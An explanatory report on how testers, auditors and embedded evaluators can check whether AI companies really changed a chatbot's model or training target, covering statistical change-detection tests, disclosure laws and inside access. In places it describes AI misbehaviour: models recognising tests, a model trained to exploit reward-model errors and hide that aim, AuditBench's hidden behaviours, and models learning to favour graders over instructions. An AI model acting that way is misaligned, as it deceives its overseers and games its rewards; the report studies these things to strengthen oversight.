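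An outside tester can measure overfitting by writing a pool of prompts, dividing it at random and publishing only half. Suppose harmful answers fall from 40% to 10% on the public half and from 40% to 25% on the private half. About 15 of the 30 percentage points of improvement on the public half then extend to unfamiliar prompts, and the rest applies only to prompts the company could have seen.

The private half of the prompts stays private only until the tester sends it to the chatbot, because the company then receives those prompts and may keep them. The tester therefore needs new prompts for each round, and these could be easier or harder than the old ones. If the tester writes 1,000 prompts at the start and randomly divides them into five batches, the batches should be about equally difficult, and each round can use a new one. But the tester then loses the exact repetition that makes chatbots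 easy to test, and each round needs more prompts to allow for differences between batches. This also only partly solves the problem, because new prompts can still look like a test.

Private prompts make the result harder for others to check. Before the test, a tester can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the whole pool, a short code that would change if anyone altered a prompt. After retiring a batch of prompts, the tester can publish them with the answers and grades. Companies and other researchers could then check the grading for mistakes without having seen the prompts before the test.

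### Which layer produced the safer answers

Scripted conversations can show that a chatbot's behaviour has changed, and whether it has changed as the company claimed, for the prompts and conditions tested. They also provide better evidence of cause than scripted accounts on YouTube or TikTok do. If the tester sends the same prompts each time with web search and memory turned off, and grades all the answers together, news events and changes in what users ask can't explain a large difference. The company, or another business that hosts the model, must have changed something in the system that produced the answers. But the test doesn't show whether the difference came from the announced change or from another one made at the same time.

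A test of the finished product can miss a lot, as an example from biological safety shows. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release on 17 November 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) states that, throughout the assessment, every version with OpenAI's full production safeguards refused requests for help with evading biological screening. When OpenAI turned off the separate biological classifiers, however, an early version rarely refused. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the classifiers.

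Someone who ran the same script on the production versions before and after this update would have recorded a perfect score both times. The test would have missed a large change in how the model itself responded, because the classifiers were already blocking the requests. That change could matter if someone found a way past the classifiers.

SecureBio's tests with the classifiers off revealed the change in refusals, but they don't show that OpenAI had changed the training target. SecureBio says the versions it assessed used the same model checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) with different safeguard configurations, so the new refusals need not have come from training on a new reward.

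OpenAI runs many of its own safety tests on the model without system-level safeguards, but most outsiders can't turn off the classifiers when they test ChatGPT. An outside test and OpenAI's published score can therefore disagree even if both are accurate. A poor score in the system card and a good one in the app would suggest that the filters prevent many unsafe responses.

A company could pass a before-and-after test without changing its training target. The improvement could come from a system prompt or classifier, greater general ability, training on similar prompts, or the model detecting the test.

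At best, a tester can check predictions on which these explanations differ. Suppose a company says it now penalises answers that take a side to please the user. If it has trained the model successfully, the improvement should extend to unfamiliar topics, other languages and API conversations without the company's system prompt. If the improvement appears only in the app and only in English, a system prompt or a narrow filter is more likely. An improvement that appears everywhere would suggest that the company had changed the model itself, but the tester couldn't tell whether it had used the new penalty or trained the model to imitate examples of balanced answers, because both would produce the same answers.

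## Tests that the served model has changed

Before testers can measure how a chatbot's answers have changed, they need to know whether they are still questioning the same model. They can't tell from the model's name alone. Abraham and Bucknall recount that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used the API name deepseek-chat for ten documented releases over nineteen months. A dated snapshot should stay fixed, but outsiders usually have to trust the company that it does.

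OpenAI's older API offers a partial check: it returns a "system fingerprint" with each answer, a code for the configuration that produced it. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, collected 69,600 fingerprints for six model names between March and May 2026, always sending the same prompt with the same settings. The number of different codes per name ranged from 37 for one dated snapshot of GPT-4o to 223 for GPT-4.1, and no single code accounted for more than 19% of a name's answers. OpenAI does not publish exactly what the code covers, so the variety may only reflect different servers running the same weights. The company has marked the code as deprecated and left it out of its newer API, so outsiders have to compare the models' answers instead.

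### Comparing two batches of answers

In a two-sample test, the tester assumes that nothing has changed and then checks whether two batches of answers differ by more than chance would explain. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, applied this idea to language models. Their null hypothesis is

P(y|x) = Q(y|x) for every answer y and every prompt x in the test

P(y|x) is the probability that the reference model gives answer y to prompt x, and Q(y|x) is the same probability for the model now behind the API. The reference batch can be answers the tester saved last month. If anyone can download the model's weights, the tester can also run a copy and use its answers.

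Gao and colleagues measure the distance between the batches with a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. For one prompt,

MMD = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2E[k(p, q)]

Here p and p′ are two answers from the reference model, q and q′ are two answers from the current one, and k measures how similar two answers are. The first two terms are the average similarity within each batch, and the last is twice the average similarity between the batches. If nothing has changed, the terms should roughly cancel.

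Suppose a prompt allows only "yes" or "no", and k is 1 if two answers match and 0 if they don't. Ten requests last month produced nine yeses and one no, and ten this month produced three yeses and seven noes. Pairs of answers match 80% of the time within last month's batch, 53% within this month's, and 34% when one answer comes from each. The MMD is therefore 0.80 + 0.53 − 2 × 0.34 = 0.65.

To find out whether 0.65 is unusually large, the tester repeatedly shuffles the 20 answers, splits them into two new batches of ten and recalculates the MMD. Only about 2% of shuffles would give a value this high, so the tester can reject the null hypothesis at the usual 5% level.

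Longer answers rarely match exactly, so Gao and colleagues count the positions at which two answers have the same token (a word or piece of a word). This works well with small samples but can miss changes in which tokens appear together in an answer. Suppose people ask whether they can take two medicines together, and the old model answers "Yes, safe" or "No, unsafe" equally often. If the new model answers "Yes, unsafe" or "No, safe" equally often, each word is as common in each position as before, so the true MMD is zero even though the new answers make no sense.

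In simulations with an average of ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median power of 77.4%, so it would detect a typical change about three times in four. The changes included watermarking and quantisation, which stores the weights at lower numerical precision to save money. The test was much less likely to detect the mildest change, a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit precision.

The test could also detect training on an unrelated subject. After Gao and colleagues trained a small Llama model on 1,000 programming examples, the test detected a change in its continuations of Wikipedia passages more than half the time. If a company says it has retrained a model on a new target, the outputs should differ at least slightly even on prompts unrelated to that target. Outsiders could therefore challenge some of these claims if a sensitive test found no difference.

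In summer 2024 Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints, each a particular model at a particular host, that served four of Meta's open-weight Llama models. Each audit cost a dollar or less. Eleven endpoints differed from the weights Meta had published. One host's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a completely different model.

Such a result does not prove that a host changed the weights. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports that the MMD can be large even between copies of the same model at Together AI, a reputable host, because of differences in the software that runs them. In the same experiments, the test detected quantisation of smaller models less than 20% of the time.

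### Tracking the probabilities of a single token

Collecting 250 answers every hour is expensive. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) presents a much cheaper test for APIs that return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities a model gives to its most likely next tokens.

1. Send the single letter "x" and request one token of output.
2. Record the log-probabilities of the likeliest tokens.
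3. Repeat the request, because the values fluctuate slightly even if nothing has changed.
4. Calculate each token's average log-probability in the earlier period and in the later one.
5. Average the absolute differences between the two periods over all the tokens.
6. Shuffle the requests between the periods to see how often chance would produce a difference this large.

Suppose the probability of the most likely token falls from 50% to 40% (a log-probability of −0.69 to −0.92). A tester who sees only the chosen tokens would need almost 400 answers from before the change and as many from after it for an 80% chance of detecting the fall, while one who sees the log-probabilities needs only a few requests.

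At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly monitoring with this method would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for the MMD test. In controlled experiments, this method could detect a single step of further training. A one-letter prompt is enough because training usually adjusts all the weights, which slightly changes the probabilities for every prompt. Updates made with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, were harder to detect.

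During 2025 the team monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the trade-off in such monitoring between false alarms and delay in detecting a real change. If the team had used the 5% level for every hourly check, it could have expected about 227 false alarms a day. It therefore reported a change only when the difference was at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average and exceeded a fixed minimum.

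The team found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them on open-weight models. Most of the endpoints served open-weight models, but this explains only part of the imbalance. OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure had three suspected changes in 11.3 years of monitoring, summed across endpoints. The other seven providers had 34 in 31.5 years, about four times the rate. Those seven mostly host models that other companies trained, so their changes are weak evidence of whether a developer has kept a promise about training.

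The team found no changes at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. One of these was a GPT-4o snapshot for which Ristea and Mavroudis later counted 129 system fingerprints. The two studies covered different months, but their results suggest that many of the fingerprints did not correspond to noticeable changes in output.

The team could not confirm the 37 suspected changes. When it asked about some earlier ones, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details. Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

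This test requires log-probabilities, but only 23% of the endpoints the team could reach through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers, returned them. In September 2025 OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which makes each request more expensive.

### Prompts on which the model is undecided

A later method, B3IT, needs only the tokens themselves. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, built it around "border inputs", prompts for which the model gives two or more tokens almost the same top score. The probability of token i depends on its score zᵢ and on the temperature T, a setting that controls randomness:

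pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Suppose two tokens tie at a score of 5.00, well above all the others, so the model chooses each about half the time. A small update then lowers one score to 4.99. At a temperature of 1, the split moves only to about 50.2% and 49.8%, a change too small for a tester to notice in practice. At 0.001, the model chooses the higher-scoring token more than 99.99% of the time. On an ordinary prompt, one token already has a clear lead, so the model gives the same answer before and after the update.

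Exact ties should almost never happen, but the limited precision of computer arithmetic and small differences between servers make them common enough to use. The test has four steps.

1. Send a thousand or more very short prompts three times each, at a temperature of zero.
2. Keep five that produce more than one first token.
3. Send each of these 50 times to record a baseline.
4. At each later check, send each one three more times and compare the tokens with the baseline.

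If a token that used to appear half the time disappears, the model has probably changed. Three requests are too few to be sure, because an unchanged model with a 50/50 split would give the same token three times in a row a quarter of the time. In live monitoring, the researchers therefore averaged results from the five prompts and counted a change only if the difference lasted at least four days.

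Researchers monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight changes. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them. On 29 January 2026, the company redirected requests for a model developed by Mistral to a different Mistral model twice its size. Hourly monitoring would cost an average of $0.52 per endpoint per year.

The researchers found border inputs on about three-quarters of the 131 endpoints they searched. At two others, they could not use the method because the host hid the model's reasoning, which contains the first token. The same problem could affect any chatbot whose reasoning is hidden. Border inputs also differ between models, so a tester may have to find new ones after a change.

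### Harmless alarms and missed changes

A very sensitive test will also detect changes that have nothing to do with a model's objective. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that collects 800 short answers every few hours and compares them with a baseline. In December 2025 the monitor raised an alarm about a model hosted by Parasail. The company confirmed that a machine had failed and that it had switched to another hardware provider. A month earlier, the monitor had raised an alarm at almost every check of the open-weight model Kimi K2 when DeepInfra hosted it, but at none when the host was Moonshot, the company that made the model.

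Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask models to choose from short lists of letters, numbers or colours, because models differ in which options they pick most often. With 250 requests costing less than five cents, they could usually tell 16 recent models apart. But for some models, even a minor change to the system prompt or settings made the test wrongly identify an unchanged model as a different one. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that the test alone can't distinguish a new model from a change elsewhere in the service.

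One way to handle this uncertainty is to report a difference in behaviour separately from evidence about its cause. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) does this in an audit of unofficial resellers of well-known models. Of 24 endpoints, 11 failed an identity test, but the researchers treated a failure as evidence of substitution only if the answers matched a specific other model. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84% of a set of medical questions correctly through the official API, but about 37% through the resellers. A safety study that used such a reseller might have tested a different model from the one it named.

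The same tests can miss a change that matters much more. Suppose a company adds a classifier that blocks questions about one dangerous subject, and one in 10,000 real questions is about that subject. The prompt "x" never activates the classifier, so the log-probabilities the model returns for it stay the same. A sample of 250 randomly chosen real questions would have only a 2.5% chance of including one on the subject. If the company also moved the model to cheaper hardware that week, the tester would detect the hardware change but miss the classifier.

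If the company instead taught the model the rule through training, the log-probabilities would probably shift. Steady log-probabilities are therefore fairly good evidence that the company has not retrained a snapshot, but weak evidence that the rest of the product is unchanged. A detected shift is even weaker evidence that the company has retrained the model as announced, because lowering the precision of the weights could also cause it.

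A company could also recognise a standard test and send those requests to the old model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) makes this harder by using ordinary questions and asking each only once. The test ranks the API's answer among many answers from a trusted copy of the model. If the two models are the same, the rank is equally likely to fall anywhere from lowest to highest. The test requires the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on a proprietary chatbot.

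### Testing for a shift in one behaviour

To check whether behaviour changed as claimed, a tester has to score the answers for that behaviour. Repeating the test after every update increases the risk of false alarms. Even if the model never changed, thirty independent tests at the 5% level would have a 79% chance of producing at least one false alarm.

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, solve this problem with a sequential test, which the tester can check after every batch of prompts. It works like a series of bets. The tester begins with an imaginary wealth of 1 and sends each prompt to both the old and the new version. A program scores both answers for a behaviour such as toxicity, and the tester multiplies the wealth by

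S = (1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / exp(ε)

The old answer's score is b and the new answer's is b′. A small neural network learns the betting rule φ from earlier prompts, and ε is the largest shift the tester will ignore. The tester declares a change when the tester's wealth from betting reaches 20. If the shift is no larger than ε, the wealth can't grow on average, and the chance that it reaches 20 is at most 5%, however long the test runs.

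Suppose ε is 0 and φ is 0.2 for a clean answer and −0.2 for a toxic one. When the old version gives a clean answer and the new version a toxic one, the wealth is multiplied by 1.4. When the reverse happens, it is multiplied by 0.6, and when both answers are clean or both are toxic, it doesn't change. If the versions are equally toxic, gains and losses are equally likely and the average factor is 1. If the new version is more toxic, gains are more likely than losses, and nine gains without a loss would raise the wealth from 1 to 20.7.

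Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three small models in stages. With up to 2,000 answers, they detected even the least altered versions of the Llama model almost 80% of the time. When they compared each original model with itself, false alarms stayed below 5%. They also detected increases in toxicity after training the Llama model on unrelated tasks, including one set that combined describing computer code with spotting stereotypes.

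This test comes closer than a general alarm to checking an announcement, because the tester chooses a behaviour the company has promised to change. The test can raise an alarm for a shift in either direction, so the tester still has to check whether toxicity rose or fell. Richter and colleagues warn that the test is not designed to find isolated changes such as backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that only a particular trigger sets off.

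For decisions such as whether to answer or refuse, *RADE* (2026) proposes a simpler measure, the share of prompts on which two versions produce different outcomes. This measure misses a change from good advice to bad, since both count as answers. It also needs a correction for chance, because even an unchanged model sometimes produces different outcomes on the same prompt.

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, first compares an unchanged model with itself and then measures changes of known strength. He trained two small open-weight models on medical advice and varied how much of it was harmful. The harmful advice made the models more self-interested and more willing to comply with dangerous requests. An average score across all the behaviours would have missed the shift because it was concentrated in a few of them. Chishti, Oyinloye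 and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, similarly found that tests of specific risks could reveal failures that overall scores missed.

One of Kaplan's models could reason before answering, which hid the change. When up to three-quarters of its training examples were harmful, its answers were indistinguishable from those of a model trained only on correct advice. With reasoning switched off, its answers got steadily worse as the harmful share increased. A tester who uses only the default setting could conclude that a model's safety behaviour is unchanged when it has deteriorated for customers who turn reasoning off to save money.

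Kaplan also describes a study by Kirgis and co-authors that tested GPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same API name. The balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. This result is direct evidence about safety behaviour, which a fingerprint can't provide. But Kaplan notes that the study, like others of its kind, did not report the smallest change it could reliably detect.

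All these tests require the tester to choose in advance which behaviour to examine. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) compares methods that look for unexpected differences instead. In one, a language model reads answers from both versions and suggests how they differ. A tester could then check each suggestion on new prompts.

### Linking a published evaluation to the model in use

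Even a reliable test for change needs a baseline. If a company publishes safety results for a new model, outsiders need to know which snapshot the company tested and whether users get the same one. Abraham and Bucknall looked for this information in the public documents and APIs of nine developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Seven of the nine also run a consumer chatbot.

| What the company provides | Number of companies |
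|---|---|
| Numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
| The exact snapshot it evaluated | 1 of 9, in part |
| A way to match an API answer to the published evaluation | 0 of 9 |
| The snapshot that serves its chatbot | 0 of 7 |
| Terms that do not restrict benchmarking | 3 of 9 |

OpenAI published a detailed safety report for GPT-5, covering systems it called gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main. Its API offers dated snapshots such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, but OpenAI did not specify in the report which snapshot produced the results. A tester who gets a different result can't tell whether OpenAI made a mistake, changed the model or evaluated another version.

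Anthropic is the partial exception because it states that it evaluated the final released snapshot of Claude Opus 4.7, and customers can request that snapshot by name. However, some of its results for dangerous capabilities are the highest scores from several internal versions, including some without safeguards. Outsiders also cannot confirm that the model answering them is the one Anthropic evaluated.

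Replicate, which hosts models, identifies each version by a content hash, a cryptographic fingerprint of its files. Older versions remain available, so a tester can record a version's hash and return to that version later. The tester still has to trust Replicate to run the version it names, unless the company adds a cryptographic proof of the kind discussed in the next section.

The companies' terms of service are another obstacle. Cohere explicitly prohibits benchmarking, even though it has one of the highest overall scores for disclosure. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses against competing products, which Abraham and Bucknall think could plausibly cover benchmarking. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its API under such a clause, and news reports mentioned benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. The wording may also discourage academics from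 testing a chatbot's safety, even though they are not rival developers. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for benchmarking done in good faith for research, auditing or governance.

One person scored all the companies, and a co-author checked whether the evidence supported each score but did not score the companies independently. This matters most for the count of benchmarking restrictions, since five of the six depend on how broadly one reads a clause. The zeros in the table are more reliable, because Abraham and Bucknall searched for counterexamples to each, and a single one would have overturned it.

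## Access inside the company and proofs about training

To check a claim about the training target, someone has to see things that companies normally keep secret, such as the reward, the training data or the weights. The law forces companies to disclose a little of this. Auditors and researchers working inside a company can see much more, but the public has to trust them and accept their redactions. Cryptographers are trying to reduce the need for trust by developing proofs that keep the secrets hidden.

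### Disclosure laws and false statements

Among current laws, the European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring companies to disclose a model's objective. A company that offers a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation of its training methods and what it designed the model to optimise for, which the European Commission can demand to see. Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to fine a company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for supplying misleading information. But the public sees only a summary of the training content, which doesn't have to describe the reward.

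American laws focus more on false statements. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, forbids developers of the most advanced models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Large developers also may not mislead the public about whether they follow their own safety frameworks, and they face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

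A false claim about training a chatbot not to flatter people would usually fall outside the California law, because flattery is not a catastrophic risk. The Federal Trade Commission could treat the claim as deceptive if it misled consumers about something that mattered to them. The commission can demand internal records, but it generally can't impose a civil penalty for a company's first deception of this kind.

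These penalties deter false statements only if someone can check the statements against the records. In a May 2026 review, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, found a mistake in an Anthropic risk report. Anthropic had argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, and had cited a survey of how people at the company used them. Its summary of the results counted one missing answer as a "no". METR, which had seen non-public material, expected Anthropic to update the public version.

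The error concerned a survey, not training, but a reader who had only Anthropic's summary could hardly have found it. A mistaken sentence about which reward the company used would be just as hard to spot. METR also thought that the survey was too small and that the published evidence did not support Anthropic's conclusion. It still agreed with the conclusion because of later evidence from other sources.

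An accurate statement can also leave out how uncertain the company is. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version put the central estimate just below two and said it was plausible that the company had exceeded two. METR, which read the private version, calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

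### Audits under the Digital Services Act

Europe's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to pay for an independent audit every year. Platforms must also explain the main parameters of their recommenders and let users change them, including through an option that does not rely on profiling. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examined how auditors checked these and other duties in the first audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, which covered August 2023 to June 2024.

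The auditors followed a general assurance standard whose methods come from financial auditing. They can read documents and samples of code, watch a procedure, interview managers, ask third parties for confirmation or repeat a procedure themselves. These methods work well for an accounting control, which should keep operating the same way, but a recommender keeps learning from new data and may behave differently a week after the auditors leave.

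The auditors describe only briefly how they tested the recommender settings. The accountancy firm EY wrote that it had inspected YouTube's recommendations before and after changing the options, and found that they "influence the main parameters" of the recommender. It did not measure how large the influence was. In nearly identical reports on Facebook and Instagram, EY wrote that users could easily find the setting and change it at any time.

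A simple before-and-after comparison of recommendations is weak evidence that a setting works. In the 2021 YouTube audit by Tomlein and co-authors, identical bots shared only about 70% of their recommendations, so an auditor who changed a setting and saw 30% new videos might have seen only random variation. A control account with the old setting would solve this problem, but EY's published description does not mention one.

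KPMG, which audited TikTok, was more candid, saying it could not determine whether the options had altered the recommendations properly throughout the period because it lacked enough evidence about all the changes TikTok had made to its recommenders. Solarova and colleagues found that TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditors admitted such limits, while the other platforms received positive ones despite similar difficulties. If this pattern persists, platforms will get better audit results when their auditors disclose less about these limits.

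Solarova and colleagues read only the public versions of the reports, and the confidential annexes may describe more thorough tests. They also point out that the law doesn't specify how much evidence is enough. Guidehouse, by contrast, could check Meta's housing adverts against a numerical target.

Another weakness is that auditors sometimes depend on what the platform tells them. Earlier research found that TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented. An auditor who relied on such explanations to learn how the recommender worked would have reached the wrong conclusion. Even a thorough test of a user setting shows only that users can change their recommendations. To check an announced change of objective, an auditor would have to compare the ranking code and its weights before and after the change, then confirm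 that the platform was running that code.

### Searching for a deliberately hidden objective

In 2025 Marks and co-authors, many of them at Anthropic, tested how much inside access helps investigators identify a model's objective. They trained a language model to pursue an objective that they hid from the investigators. The objective was to get high scores from reward models, the programs that score answers during training, even where those programs make mistakes.

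The researchers trained the model on invented documents about 52 such mistakes, including a supposed preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit most of these mistakes, and finally to conceal its aim when users asked about it. The model also exploited mistakes that appeared only in the documents, which suggests that it had learned the general aim and not just a list of habits.

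Four teams then had up to three days to investigate the model. They knew that something might be wrong with it, but not what.

| Teams | Access | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Three teams | Weights and training data, as well as conversations | All three found the objective |
| One team | Conversations through an API only | Did not find it |

The successful teams searched the training data, questioned the model in unusual ways and used sparse autoencoders, tools that separate a network's internal activity into recognisable concepts. A team looking for odd behaviour might notice the chocolate in the recipes, then search the training data for related text and find the documents that explained it.

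The result is discouraging for outsiders who have only an API, but it comes from only one team. That team also had a harder task than someone checking an announcement, because it did not know which objective to look for. If Anthropic had announced that the model no longer tried to please reward models, the team could have tested known mistakes one by one. The other three teams, however, had an unusually easy task because the training data included documents that described the mistakes in plain English. Ordinary training for a new reward may not leave such explicit evidence.

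Sheshadri and co-authors made the experiment repeatable in 2025 by rebuilding the model from Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 70B, so anyone with enough computing power can examine it. That same year, Bricken and co-authors at Anthropic gave the original task to an automated investigator, a language model with tools. It found the hidden objective in 13% of its investigations, and in 42% when another program combined the findings of many investigations.

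AuditBench, a 2026 benchmark by Sheshadri and co-authors, contains 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as deferring to users. An automated investigator did best with tools that only converse with the model, while tools that examine its internals helped less consistently. This result is more encouraging for outsiders than the first experiment's. However, finding a hidden behaviour is easier than finding the reason for it, because different rewards can produce the same outputs. The benchmark's hidden behaviours were also easier to uncover when they had been taught through invented documents than through example conversations.

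### Comparing weights before and after training

With open-weight models, outsiders can examine training more directly by downloading the versions from before and after it. The simplest check is whether the weights differ. If a company says it has retrained a model but the new weights are identical to the old ones, the claim is false for that model, and any change in behaviour must come from something else, such as a new system prompt.

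If the weights do differ, researchers can subtract one version from the other:

ΔW = W_after − W_before

The size of ΔW in each part of the network shows where training changed the network most. The structure of ΔW can reveal the training method. Suppose one layer is a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, or about 16.8 million numbers. An update made with LoRA might be built from only 65,536 numbers, and standard linear algebra can detect this even though every weight has changed. But a company can use the same method to make a model more honest or more flattering, so identifying the method provides little evidence about the training target.

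Researchers can learn more about what a model was trained on by running the versions from before and after training on the same text and comparing their internal activity. Minder and co-authors found in 2025 that training on a narrow subject changes this activity even on the first few words of unrelated text. When they amplified the difference and added it to the model's activity, the model wrote text that resembled its training data. A model trained on false facts about baking, for example, might start writing about cakes. The traces became much weaker when the researchers mixed ordinary text into the training data, as a company often would.

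Both sets of weights also allow an outsider to calculate the exact probability of an answer before and after training, without drawing any samples. In the formula for training with a reward and a penalty, the difference in reward between a blunt answer and a flattering one is

gap = β × (ln[p_after(blunt)/p_after(flattering)] − ln[p_before(blunt)/p_before(flattering)])

If the probability of the blunt answer rises from 70% to 90%, and the model otherwise gives the flattering answer, the gap is β × (ln 9 − ln 2.33), or about 1.35β. The outsider still needs to know β and has to assume that training produced the best possible model for that reward.

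The outsider also has to assume that the company trained the model with a reward. If the company had instead trained it to imitate blunt answers until it gave them 90% of the time, the formula would still produce 1.35β. For proprietary models such as ChatGPT and Claude, outsiders can't make even this comparison unless the company gives them access.

### METR inside Anthropic

In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave outside evaluators at METR more access than usual, but did not yet embed them. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies shared their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited chains of thought. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading company embed evaluators who would help assess "training pipelines and processes" as well as finished models.

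Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for giving evaluators access inside the company. Outside evaluators had often seen only the final version of a model, shortly before release. By then the model may recognise tests, and problems from earlier in its development may no longer be visible. An evaluator with checkpoints from throughout a training run can see when a behaviour appeared and compare that date with the company's records of its changes.

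Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR had begun receiving "employee-like access". The company said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, partly because information about training is commercially sensitive. According to a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk teams, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

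Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted material.

An assessment that METR had begun before this announcement shows how much redaction can matter. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time METR researchers worked inside Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. The researchers interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR accepted no payment but used Anthropic's models for free. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before,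 though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR reports that it could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can at least see where the gaps are.

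The assessment was about the speed of research, so it does not show what Anthropic rewards its models for. A similar report on the training target would probably face the same difficulty. Details of a reward could help competitors, so a reader might learn that METR had confirmed a new penalty for flattery but not how it worked.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and too little independence, and that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority METR has. Gyges cites METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. An accountant with such ties to a client might have to withdraw from an audit. These ties don't show that any of METR's findings is wrong, and METR has twice publicly criticised how Anthropic presented its evidence.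 But a critic who suspects bias can't recheck the evidence that Anthropic has redacted.

### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November 2026 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each of the four organisations has a different task.

| Assessor | Task |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether training encourages this |
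| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later its monitoring |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's internal alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking |
| Goodfire | Analysis of models' internal activity to help monitor and correct training |

Apollo Research's task comes closest to checking a training target. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims Apollo will assess, the first being that training "did not incentivize subversion". OpenAI will supply selected checkpoints, relevant training data, records of training interventions and conversations with researchers. According to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people will spend four months at OpenAI. The work had only just begun in early December. The team plans to publish one report on training incentives and another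 on the remaining questions.

An assessor with this kind of access could test a claimed penalty for flattery directly. Suppose it used OpenAI's reward to score 1,000 pairs of equally accurate answers, with one answer in each pair more flattering than the other. If the flattering answer scored higher in 600 pairs, the reward would favour flattery overall, regardless of the written policy. If the blunter answer scored higher in 950 pairs, the assessor would still have to check that OpenAI had used this version of the reward throughout the training run, and that the run had produced the model now in ChatGPT.

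The assessor would also need to know what the model had learned from the reward. Apollo Research reports that its earlier work with OpenAI found that models can increasingly favour what the grader rewards over users' instructions or the stated preferences of OpenAI's leaders as reinforcement learning progresses. OpenAI could therefore describe its intended target truthfully while the model learned to satisfy a grader that measured something slightly different. Testers with only the finished chatbot could hardly have discovered this trend, because doing so requires comparing different stages of training.

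OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can't publish what employees say in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that OpenAI had turned off the flattery penalty halfway through training, Apollo would have to find this in the records or ask OpenAI to attest to it before publishing it. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal.

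METR will look at a single training run but can set its own priorities within that run. It can draw samples from the run's checkpoints and read the answers the model gave during training. If the records include the scores, METR could learn from those answers which behaviour scored well in practice. A finding about this run may not apply to earlier runs or to the smaller models that many customers use.

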